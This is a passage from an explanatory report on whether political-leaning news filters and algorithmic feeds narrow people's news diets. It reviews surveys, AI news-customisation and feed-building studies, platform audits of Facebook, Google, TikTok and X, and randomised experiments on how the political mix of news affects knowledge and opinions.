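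Across the 40 countries that the institute surveyed in both 2020 and 2026, the share of people who said they prefer news sources that share their views fell by four percentage points, and the share who answered "don't know" rose by five. So demand for such sources does not seem to be growing, at least according to what people tell pollsters.

The 22 percent is a poor estimate of how many readers would want a threshold. As Garrett's distinction suggests, people can like a paper that shares their politics without wanting to hide the others. Some of the 45 percent might also want a threshold, if they regard the other side's outlets as biased and their own as normal. The institute notes that some people who say they prefer sources without a point of view must in practice rely on openly opinionated ones. Some opinionated outlets also don't admit to being so. Fox News, for example, used to market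 itself as "fair and balanced".

The like-minded group also matters more to publishers than its size suggests. Its members tend to be very interested in politics and to place themselves on the left or the right. They look at the news many times a day, comment on it and share it, and are more likely than others to pay for it online. If they were twice as likely to pay as everyone else, this 22 percent of the public would make up about 36 percent of paying readers. A company deciding whether to build a one-sided filter would focus on paying readers.

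In 24 of the countries surveyed, at least half the public prefers sources without a point of view, but in seven, including several populous countries of the Global South, more people choose like-minded sources than any other kind. Fewer people want impartial sources in countries where more people get their news mainly from social media, though the institute warns that this doesn't show which causes which. Nearly all the experiments in this area had American participants, and a filter that few people use in one country might be popular in another.

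### A news app with a political setting

People asked what news they prefer may give answers that sound respectable, so it helps to watch what they choose. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, did this with their own app, TailorMadeTimes, which used AI to rewrite Associated Press stories to the reader's taste. Readers could make a story simpler, more entertaining, more positive, more negative, more liberal or more conservative, but only one at a time, and the facts stayed the same.

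Unlike a threshold, the app never hid a story. A Democrat who chose the Liberal version of a report on a Republican tax bill would still learn that the bill had passed. The app can show whether people want their own side's slant when they can get it with one tap and without losing any information.

In a preliminary experiment with 5,005 Americans, about 40 percent more people downloaded the app when they heard that they could tailor the articles. It made little difference whether the pitch included political rewrites or the removal of opinion.

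In the main experiment, participants received incentives to use the app for ten days and spent about four minutes a day on it. One group could choose Liberal and Conservative versions. It spent 37 percent of its time on the default Regular version. Democrats in the group spent 24 percent of their time on the Liberal version, and Republicans spent 25 percent of theirs on the Conservative one. A second group could choose Facts Only, which the app described as less opinionated, instead of the political versions. It spent 46 percent of its time on Facts Only and 18 percent on Regular, even though Regular was still the default. This pattern held for both parties.

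The drop from 37 to 18 percent suggests that many readers in the political group weren't attached to the Regular version, but used it because it was the closest option to what they wanted or because they hadn't changed the setting. Many chose a plainer version when the app offered one.

The quarter of reading time spent on one's own side is harder to interpret. It could mean that one Democrat in four never left the Liberal version, or that every Democrat used it some of the time. Only a reader who never left would look much like Sunstein's imagined subscriber to the Daily Me. The figure isn't directly comparable to the 22 percent in the Reuters Institute survey, because it is a share of reading time among Americans willing to try an AI news app, while the survey's figure is a share of people in dozens of countries.

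The experiment also helps explain why what people say and what they read so often differ. People seem to read what is in front of them even when they didn't want it. A control group got one of the eight versions at random, with no label and no way to change it. Once the incentives ended, these people spent about as long on the app whichever version they had. Judging by reading time alone, the public would seem to like negative news as much as any other kind. But readers who could choose spent just 2 percent of their time on the More Negative version. The control group was also less satisfied with its news, mostly because of people who had received negative or slanted articles.

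The name of the Facts Only button may have attracted readers, but the text itself must also have had some appeal. People in the control group did not know which version they were reading. Among those who had complained beforehand that the news was too opinionated, the ones who happened to get the Facts Only version used the app significantly more.

None of this fits well with the audiences American opinion shows attract. Chopra and colleagues point to research in which viewers regard opinion programmes as highly informative, especially when they agree with them. Such a viewer could watch a partisan host every evening and truthfully say she wants facts. If she set a threshold to remove opinion, she would probably start with opinion from the other side.

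### Tired of politics or tired of one side

Some people who use filters are tired of news in general. In the same annual survey, 40 percent of respondents in 2025 said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. The most common reason was the effect of news on their mood. Others were worn out by the amount of news or by coverage of war.

A threshold on political leaning would do little to address most of these complaints, because left and centre outlets also cover wars. Snoozing politics on X or putting the phone away would do more to help a reader who wants to feel better.

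The survey question doesn't measure how many people avoid one side in particular, as Norm Pattis did when he gave up *The New York Times*. If many do, some of the 40 percent might use filters based on political leaning.

### What people ask feed builders for

When people describe a feed in their own words instead of choosing from preset options, their requests show what they would like to remove without being prompted. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, recruited 15 Bluesky users, who built 36 feeds with the Princeton tool of the same name and used them for a median of 11 days. Fifteen of the feeds included an instruction to exclude or reduce something.

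The researchers don't break those 15 down by subject, but the political requests they quote are nearly all about politics in general. One user wanted to avoid "really political takes" along with outrage bait and repetitive posts. Another listed politics next to sad news, rudeness and arguments. A third had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to get rid of political posts, but they still got through. This user follows researchers who also post about politics, and was delighted that Bonsai could keep the research and drop the rest. Someone else asked for a feed with no mention of the United States, which in 2025 would have removed a lot of politics too.

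In one request that differed from the rest, a participant asked for trustworthy, respectable and neutral sources and added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". This is a leaning threshold expressed in words. It also resembles what Kathleen Hall Jamieson thinks people mean by unbiased news, except that this reader had noticed the bias and was content with it.

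Some participants were uneasy about writing rules to filter their feeds. One said that they were always creating an echo chamber on ordinary feeds anyway, but "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Another wanted to see less of a particular conflict for their mental health, but felt it was wrong to put this in writing when the people living through it couldn't tune it out. Dylko's team expected this discomfort. It might be weaker with a slider, which lets users hide half the political spectrum in one movement without writing anything.

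All but one of the 15 were academics, and Bluesky's users are not politically typical, so the proportions are a poor guide to the wider public. Academics might be unusually reluctant to admit to wanting one-sided news, or unusually keen to avoid politics because their feeds are full of colleagues discussing it.

Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Pilot*, looked more closely at how people remove posts from their feeds. They added controls to a Bluesky feed that let users click an author or a word in a post and then raise it, lower it or filter it out. In a first study, with seven people, participants used filters when they were certain and adjustable weights for milder preferences. They usually thought about what to include in advance, but excluded things right after seeing a post they disliked.

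A reader might set a news threshold in the same way, after one infuriating article. In the second study, seven of the ten participants expected to press the quick buttons constantly but to open the list of stored preferences only every week or two. Goyal and colleagues call the result "preference debt", the work that piles up when old rules no longer match what a person wants. One participant expected to spoil the feed with quick reactions and to have to repair it regularly.

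Here too, politics came up as a topic. One person wanted to see less of it, found no keyword that captured it, and lowered the priority of particular people instead. This workaround can unintentionally turn a topic filter into a leaning filter, depending on whom a reader lowers. If the liberals in a reader's feed post about politics and gardening while the conservatives post only about politics, she will lower the conservatives.

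Many people don't fully describe the feed they want at the first attempt. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 Americans to describe a feed in writing. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they liked or disliked in a post. The other half wrote a second description using written guidance. After the interview, 48 percent preferred the new feed, 29 percent preferred the one from their first description, and the rest were neutral. Written guidance made no reliable difference.

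The interview makes requests more detailed, and much of the added detail is exclusions. One participant began with two sentences asking for unbiased, well-sourced news and ended with a specification more than a page long. It ruled out opinion without reporting, and marked down partisan takes, culture-war framing, calls to contact one's representatives, and foreign news with no clear bearing on the United States. Some of that probably came from the participant's answers and some from the model's suggestions, which people often copied. The participant had asked for neutrality, but a language model ended up deciding which posts were too partisan to show, and models have trouble judging political slant.

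Several people who preferred their original feed complained that the interview had made the new one repetitive. Popowski and colleagues warn that people could use such tools to avoid news completely, or to build extreme bubbles in which they never see opposing reports. Each participant made only one feed, in a single session, so the study can't show how often that would happen.

Six of the ten participants in the second Pilot study also wanted more variety, more balance or a small, steady supply of unfamiliar posts. One wanted about a tenth of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences. Pilot's controls act on particular kinds of post, and the interview system rates posts one at a time, so neither could control the balance of the whole feed. For example, a reader could tell either system which posts to hide, but could not ask for one conservative article for every three liberal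 ones.

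## How far personalised feeds already narrow political news

In 2014, liberal Americans on Facebook were already getting roughly the three-to-one mix that Pilot's users couldn't request. About a quarter of the serious news their friends shared came from the conservative side, although none of them had set a threshold. How much a filter narrows a reader's news depends on how much opposing news would reach them without it.

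News reaches a reader in steps. Publishers put out articles, friends and followed accounts pass some of them on, software selects and ranks them, and the reader opens a few and perhaps shares one. The political mix can narrow at each step, and studies disagree about where it narrows most.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured most of these steps for 10.1 million American users who gave their politics on their profiles. The data covered 226,000 "hard" news stories, on subjects such as politics and world affairs, over six months from July 2014. They scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it, so the score describes the story's audience, not its wording. Friends' posts gave these users 3.8 billion chances to see the stories. The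 stories appeared on screen 903 million times, and users clicked on them 59 million times.

The software was 8 percent less likely to show liberals an opposing story than an agreeable one, and 5 percent less likely for conservatives. Among the stories they were shown, liberals were 6 percent less likely to click on an opposing one, and conservatives were 17 percent less likely. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from those figures, and they count every story that wasn't opposing as agreeable.

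| Share of hard news that was opposing | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Among stories friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| After the software ranked them | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Among stories users opened | 21.5% | 29.8% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited opposing news more than the algorithm did. That is clearly right for conservatives. For liberals, the algorithm's ranking reduced opposing news slightly more than their choices of what to click did, so the conclusion holds only if choosing friends counts as choosing news, and most people don't choose friends for the articles they post. Messing, a co-author, later conceded that the paper's wording left out Facebook's friend recommendations, which help determine whose posts a user can see.

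Still, ranking removed about 1.5 points of a liberal's opposing news, and a strict threshold would have removed all 24.

### The dispute over 2020

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) compared all the political news that 208 million American users could have seen during the 2020 election with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. Ideological segregation was high and rose at each step. A substantial part of the news had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. That part included most of the stories that Meta's outside fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

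Their measure of segregation compares the company that liberals and conservatives keep. If $c_i$ and $l_i$ are the conservative and liberal visits to item $i$, $v_i$ is all visits to it, and $c$ and $l$ are the totals for each side, then

$$I = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{c}\cdot\frac{c_i}{v_i} \;-\; \sum_i \frac{l_i}{l}\cdot\frac{c_i}{v_i}$$

The first sum measures how conservative the audience is for the average conservative's news, and the second does the same for the average liberal's. The score runs from 0, when the two sides have all their news in common, to 1, when they have none in common.

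How narrow political news appears depends on whether an "item" is an outlet or an article. Suppose a newspaper prints one column praising a tax cut and another attacking it, and ten conservatives read the first while ten liberals read the second. Counted by outlet, both groups read a paper whose audience is half conservative, so the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Counted by article, the conservatives read a column whose audience is all conservative and the liberals read one with no conservative readers, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

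In a 2023 letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing pointed out that Facebook's ranking raised ideological segregation when researchers counted by outlet, but made no meaningful difference when they counted by article. In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), he suggested a reason. Sites such as YouTube and Reddit carry material from both sides, so they look moderate as outlets. If the software happened to rank links to them lower, the remaining feed would look more segregated by outlet even if the articles were no more one-sided.

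González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure combined two opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation among articles from friends and pages, and greatly reduced it among articles from groups. They also found that the news people saw was more politically extreme after ranking than before, by either way of counting. The 2020 evidence therefore suggests that ranking separated left from right in parts of the feed, but it doesn't support a general claim that ranking did so. Neither side could measure the effect of Facebook's suggestions about which friends, pages and groups to add.

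### One-sided reading within a mixed newspaper

Democrats and Republicans can share very different stories from the same newspaper. In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and looked at which stories members of each party shared in 2017 and 2018. The Wall Street Journal had a fairly central audience, but the Journal stories that Republicans shared most disproportionately were largely conservative opinion pieces, while those that Democrats shared most disproportionately were news reports that happened to be good for Democrats. Most of the paper's readers on Twitter could therefore have seen only one of these two sets of stories. Green and colleagues say that scoring whole outlets can make this mix look like moderation, especially for outlets near the centre.

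Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained a language model on more than 4,400 articles that human raters had scored for slant. They used it to score about a million hard news articles that the 100 most visited American outlets published in 2019. About 67 percent of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. On Facebook, the gap in average slant between the articles Democrats read and those Republicans read was about as wide as the gap between the average Washington Post article and the average Washington Times article. It was 50 percent wider than scoring whole outlets would have shown.

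An outlet-level threshold of 3 lets all of the Journal through, but a left-leaning reader who reaches the paper through her friends' links may see only the stories liberals like.

Braghieri and colleagues also found that the articles appearing in people's feeds explained 82 percent of the gap, which leaves a much smaller role for what people chose to open. Friends and followed pages also determine what appears, so this figure doesn't measure the algorithm's influence. By a rough calculation, a feed that simply reflected friends' posts would have been 59 percent as polarised as what users saw. The other 41 percent comes from some mixture of followed pages, groups and ranking, which the calculation can't separate.

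### What Google showed and what people chose

Search makes it easier to separate what the software shows from what readers choose, because researchers can record both the results page and the clicks. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The extension saved each page of Google results as it appeared on screen, for 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers also collected the links people followed and the rest of their browsing.

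News sites' scores run from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for sites that only Republicans shared. The table gives the difference on this scale between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| Year | Results Google showed | Results people followed | All news sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| 2020 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.134 |

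In 2020, the search results shown to liberals and conservatives differed in political leaning by about as much as The Washington Post differs from The New York Times. The gap in all the news they visited was closer to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. The small gap in search results mostly disappeared when Robertson and colleagues accounted for users' search terms, age and other characteristics. However, they scored whole sites, so they could have missed a liberal and a conservative receiving different articles from the same paper.

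Search doesn't always lead people to mixed news. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that visitors who reached a news site through Google were more politically varied than those who came by other routes. But Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, found that liberals and conservatives differed most in the political news they saw when they used search engines or went straight to a site, and least when they came through portals. Both results can be true, because some people name an outlet in their search, such as "Fox News border", while others search for a topic like "flood warning" and may land on any site.

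### Why most diets look mixed

Mangold and colleagues tracked the browsing of more than 7,000 people in the US and five European countries for three months in 2019, and surveyed them about their politics. News ranged from 0.8 percent of website visits in the US to 2.7 percent in Spain. In every country, at least half of the participants never spent more than two minutes on any political article.

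Earlier tracking studies mostly found politically mixed news diets, partly because they counted visits to whole news sites, including weather and football pages, where people have little reason to avoid the other side. Commercial audience data can also count visits as short as three seconds. When Mangold and colleagues looked only at political articles that people had open for at least two minutes, segregation rose in every country. In the US it approached 0.3, a level that researchers on residential segregation have traditionally taken as a sign of enclaves.

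On average, one camp (left, centre or right) supplied more than three quarters of a person's political news. That camp could be the centre, so someone who read only a centrist broadcaster would count as having an undiverse news diet without necessarily being in an echo chamber. American conservatives were the clearest one-sided group, and many of them relied on Fox News or outlets further right.

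People who were more interested in politics were also more selective, and they accounted for most visits to political news. Most readers can therefore see a mix of views even when most political reading is one-sided. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 90 open two political articles a month, one from each side. The other ten open 60 each, 54 of them from their own side. Ninety percent of the group reads both sides equally, but 81 percent of all the articles opened come from the reader's own side.

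The size of the one-sided group also depends on which websites researchers count as partisan. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* applied two definitions to its tracking data from 2016 to 2019. The looser one counted websites more partisan than The Guardian on the left or Fox News on the right. The stricter one moved the limits to Slate and Breitbart, so a person who got all her news from the Fox News website would not have counted as one-sided.

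Mangold and colleagues couldn't see inside phone apps, where many people now meet the news.

### Feeds that don't depend on friends

The Facebook figures predate a change to its feed. Since 2020 Facebook has added posts that its software picks from accounts a user doesn't follow, which is how TikTok's main feed already worked. On such a feed, a user's friends have little effect on what appears, because the software chooses nearly everything. Researchers usually study these feeds with dummy accounts programmed to watch certain videos.

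Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 tests of TikTok's recommendations between April and November 2024 for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Each account either spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party or skipped that stage, then watched what TikTok recommended for six days. Accounts that started with Republican videos got about 11.8 percent more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts got from theirs. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Most of the difference came from videos attacking the other party, and likes, shares and follower counts didn't explain it. The researchers could classify only videos with transcripts, which made up under a quarter of the total.

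*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern a year later. The researchers ran American accounts that liked and bookmarked every video from their assigned side and skipped videos from the other. In September 2025, both left-wing and right-wing accounts received mostly videos from their own side, with an occasional opposing video, and neither side drifted further over 15 days. In January 2026, the researchers ran four accounts that liked videos from both sides equally. Left-wing videos made up roughly 85 to 90 percent of the political videos those accounts received, calculated from the reported ratio. Pecher and colleagues think that events in the US at the time may partly explain this imbalance.

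The two TikTok audits differ in their methods and on which party benefited. Ibrahim's accounts stopped signalling a preference after the first day, while Pecher's signalled one with every video. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between, since few people like every video they agree with.

Pecher's audit also found narrowing unrelated to political leaning. Accounts that showed an interest in both politics and cooking soon got cooking and almost no politics, even after the researchers fed them more political videos on the third day. For these accounts, TikTok worked more like X's snooze button than a leaning threshold. Pecher and colleagues describe similar results for YouTube, where early audits found that recommendations led towards extreme videos, but more recent ones found a pull towards mainstream material or entertainment.

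On X the evidence is patchier and dates quickly. An audit of Twitter during the 2022 midterms, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), found that ranking changed the partisan mix only a little compared with the differences between the accounts that left-leaning and right-leaning users followed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* used 2023 data from volunteers and found that, among 51 far-left participants, the software gave about 22 percent more prominence to posts from far-left accounts they followed, with a margin of error from 5 to 43 percent. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites a test from the 2024 presidential election in which new accounts got a right-leaning default timeline. The software has very little data on new accounts, so their owners can hardly have caused the lean. The paper argues that reading X's code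 can help trace such a lean to particular decisions, such as the extra reach that paying accounts get.

Bluesky's feeds are harder to summarise because users build them. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared how prominently 250 of these feeds showed nearly identical posts by different authors. This is a good test of whether a feed favours particular authors, but it doesn't measure political leaning.

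### What AI summaries change and omit

Browsers can now summarise an article on request, which changes what the reader sees after any filtering is done. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested this feature in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They collected each browser's summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A language model scored the articles and summaries for political bias.

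About 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones got a less biased summary, and nearly 95 percent of neutral articles got a neutral one. The summaries therefore reduced slant much more often than they added it, but most summaries of slanted articles were no less slanted than the originals. In a small check, the model's bias scores matched human judgement 80 percent of the time.

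The reduction was uneven. The browsers toned down 41 percent of articles that favoured Republicans, but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. Edge toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express support and hostility in different ways. For example, a summary can leave out a columnist's praise for a senator more easily than the senator's indictment. Whatever the reason, a conservative who reads only summaries will lose more of the praise for her party than of the criticism.

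A summary can also leave out a viewpoint without containing an error. Suppose an article on rent control reports a council vote, gives the tenants' case, and quotes a landlord's objection near the end. A summary that stops at the tenants' case would be accurate but one-sided. One that gives only the vote would score as perfectly neutral, but the reader would learn neither side's reasons. Xia and colleagues found that the source article supported 83 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. But they checked only the sentences in the summary, so they couldn't detect what the browser left out. They acknowledge that the summaries weaken framing and emphasis, which can tell readers how urgent or important journalists thought an event was.

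AI assistants that answer news questions go a step further, because they also pick the sources. If a reader asks what happened at the border today and the assistant answers from four outlets, it has applied a system-set filter. Earlier audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, which Xia and colleagues cite, found worrying numbers of errors in such answers. Error counts don't measure the political mix of the sources, though, and neither can an audit of browsers summarising a page the user has already opened.

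### How much of the narrowing is software

On Facebook in 2014, the share of opposing news was about 23 percentage points lower in what liberals opened than in what random users shared. Ranking accounted for about 1.5 of those points, or 6 percent of the drop. For conservatives, ranking accounted for about 12 percent of the drop. Most of the rest came from who their friends were, and some from what they chose to click. On Google, the partisan gap in the results shown was a little under a third of the gap in all the news people visited, and much of the gap in results reflected who was searching and for what.

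These figures probably understate the role of software, since they leave out its suggestions about whom to follow. The 2019 Facebook estimate attributes up to 41 percent of the polarisation in what people saw to software, but only if followed pages and groups contributed nothing. Ranking therefore seems to have caused a minority of the narrowing on feeds built around friends or searches, and probably a small one. TikTok's software makes nearly all the selections, but in the 2025 audit it mostly repeated the preferences each account had shown.

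A threshold would therefore narrow some readers' feeds much more than others'. A typical liberal on Facebook in 2014 would have lost more than a fifth of the hard news she saw, while a TikTok user who had liked only left-wing videos for two weeks would have lost an occasional clip.

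## Whether changing the political mix changes what people know and think

A liberal Facebook user who loses a fifth of her hard news to a threshold is worse off only if she ends up knowing less, forming different opinions or disliking the other party more. Researchers have studied such effects with randomised experiments, which change the political mix for some people, chosen by chance, but not for others. Any difference between the groups at the end most likely comes from the change.

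The main experiments didn't use a leaning threshold. Most of them broadened people's news, whereas a threshold narrows it. Applying their results to a threshold means assuming that removing opposing news has roughly the opposite effect of adding it.

To compare questions that use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation, $s$, measures how much people's answers ordinarily vary. If $\bar{x}_T$ is the average answer in the group whose news changed and $\bar{x}_C$ the average in the other group, then

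$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{s}$$

Suppose people rate the opposing party on a *feeling thermometer* from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If the first group's average rating ends up one degree higher than the second's, the effect is 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers often use these thermometers to measure *affective polarisation*, the dislike of people in the opposing political camp. Many studies use the gap between the ratings people give their own party and the other one.

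### Fewer posts from one's own side

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results. One experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), moved everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side lower in users' feeds for three months. The final sample had 23,377 people.

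| Source of posts | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| User's own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Only about two fifths of the space went to the opposing side, and the rest went to sources that were neither clearly liberal nor clearly conservative. People also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

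After the election, Nyhan and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and views on issues, and found no measurable difference on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as strong ideologues or people who had seen mostly like-minded posts, and found none.

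Although the change affected a large share of the feed, it removed little political news. The average person with a normal feed saw 267 posts a day. News made up about 7 percent of what a typical American user saw, or roughly 18 posts, and about half of those came from the user's own side. Cutting that half by a third removes about three news posts a day. Users could still get news from television, friends and other websites. Nyhan and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that opinions are hard to shift during a bitter presidential campaign. Users also partly offset the change by being more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

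Other experiments in the series replaced Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, reduced reshared posts or removed political adverts. None detectably changed polarisation, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from unreliable sources, but fewer uncivil ones, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study that lists the Meta experiments.

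These results are good evidence that modestly rebalancing a feed won't do much to reduce polarisation, but weaker evidence that a threshold is harmless. The like-minded experiment raised the opposing share of the feed by seven points, while a strict threshold would cut it from 21 percent to zero. Nyhan and colleagues decided, for ethical reasons, not to test narrower feeds, and warn that increasing like-minded content might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

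### What the other side's news teaches

In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried a much larger change. They paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN on weekday evenings for four weeks. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. About 300 of them were offered the payment, and the rest answered the same surveys but weren't paid to watch anything.

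The CNN group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, or about 23 hours in all. To check that people were watching, the researchers quizzed them about the programmes. Participants got an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions right, Broockman and Kalla said in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

CNN gave far more time to the pandemic, and Fox to racial protests. Broockman and Kalla call this *partisan coverage filtering*, meaning that a network chooses what to report according to whether it helps its side. CNN did this too. For example, it was much less likely than Fox to cover Donald Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

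Three days after the payments stopped, the groups believed different things. The CNN group was 6 points more likely to think other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the US, 6 points less likely to think Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Its members had also become less confident that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, but their opinion of CNN hadn't improved.

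Their politics changed much less. Ratings of Trump fell by about three degrees on a feeling thermometer, but the researchers found no effect on how people voted. Views on policing, climate change and race barely changed.

This experiment best shows what readers might fail to learn when they filter by a threshold. Viewers who heard only Fox's account were missing facts that CNN's audience knew, and CNN's audience was missing others. But the contrast probably overstates the loss for someone who sets a threshold at 3, because the centre outlets she keeps would report many of the same facts. The contrast better fits a reader who also hides the centre. The researchers also never told people to stop watching Fox, as Truth or Fiction points out, though the hours spent on CNN reduced their Fox viewing.

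Showing people more news doesn't always teach them more. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users for up to six months, starting before the 2024 election. They analysed 9,386 people in a control group with unchanged feeds and five groups with different changes. For one group of 1,444 people, the extension added stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each user's interests. News could make up as much as 15 percent of the feed. At the end, this group did no better on news knowledge than the control group.

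The Fox viewers watched for about 23 hours, knew a quiz was coming, and answered questions about subjects CNN had covered heavily. Someone scrolling past extra headlines has much less reason to remember them. A reader may therefore lose little knowledge if her threshold hides headlines she would have scrolled past, but she could lose a lot if it hides articles she would have read.

### Opinions on issues

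For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. An algorithm ranked the For You feed and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had already been using the For You feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

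Switching it on moved people to the right. The table compares users who started on the chronological feed.

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

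People switched to the ranked feed also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events and found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one held much the same opinions as those who stayed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain most of this difference. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations (11.3 percent against 26.7 percent). Some users began to follow conservative activists they saw in the ranked feed. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these users would keep seeing the activists after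 switching back to it.

To check this, the researchers examined the chronological feeds of people they had switched to the ranked feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This could also help explain why Meta's chronological experiment had no political effect, since its users had presumably spent years following accounts the algorithm had shown them.

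Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves value control more and react differently to the same posts. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The shift also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

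A leaning threshold would change a feed differently from X's algorithm, which added activists and pushed down journalism. Liberal posts on X rose by about one percentage point. In the earlier invented example, an app that hid right-leaning articles and refilled the page increased left-leaning articles from 40 in 100 to 53. That change is much bigger than the one on X, but we can't assume its effect on opinion would be proportionally bigger, since activists write to persuade and most news reports don't.

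The point about followed accounts applies most to social media filters. If a Threads user asks for fewer posts from Republicans, her request expires after three days, but she still follows any accounts she added in the meantime. In a news app without followed accounts, removing the threshold immediately restores the hidden outlets.

Adding established news outlets to people's feeds had no such effect on opinion. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) describes a large Facebook experiment in which participants were offered up to four liberal outlets to follow, up to four conservative ones, or none. The liberal outlets included HuffPost and The New York Times, and the conservative ones Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. About half of those offered outlets followed at least one, though nobody was paid to do so.

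Participants read the outlets they had followed, including those from the other side. The offer shifted the average slant of the news sites they visited over the next two weeks. The difference between the group offered liberal outlets and the group offered conservative ones was 14 percent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. But two months later, a survey of 17,635 participants found no effect on their opinions about the issues and politicians then in the news.

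Levy's participants saw professional reporting and commentary, while Gauthier's participants saw fewer news organisations and more activists. This may explain the different results, although the experiments also differed in platform, year and the questions asked.

Ground News's Blindspot feed has also been through a test. Bram (2024), in *Beyond partisan filters*, varied the stories in the feed's weekly newsletter in July 2021 and surveyed 1,234 subscribers the day before and the day after it went out. Bram tested four stories:

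- The Biden administration's decision to turn back refugees fleeing Cuba by sea, which left-leaning outlets had mostly ignored.
- Its assessment that covid was as likely to have come from a laboratory leak as from animals, which left-leaning outlets had also mostly ignored.
- A Republican governor's statement that vaccine misinformation kills people, which right-leaning outlets had mostly ignored.
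- Leaked documents said to show a Kremlin plot to put Trump in the White House, which right-leaning outlets had covered less.

Only the Cuban story seemed to change views. After receiving it, Democrats saw less difference between the two parties on the issue, and Republicans became more favourable to admitting the refugees. Bram suggests the story had this effect because it was surprising: Biden had promised to admit more refugees.

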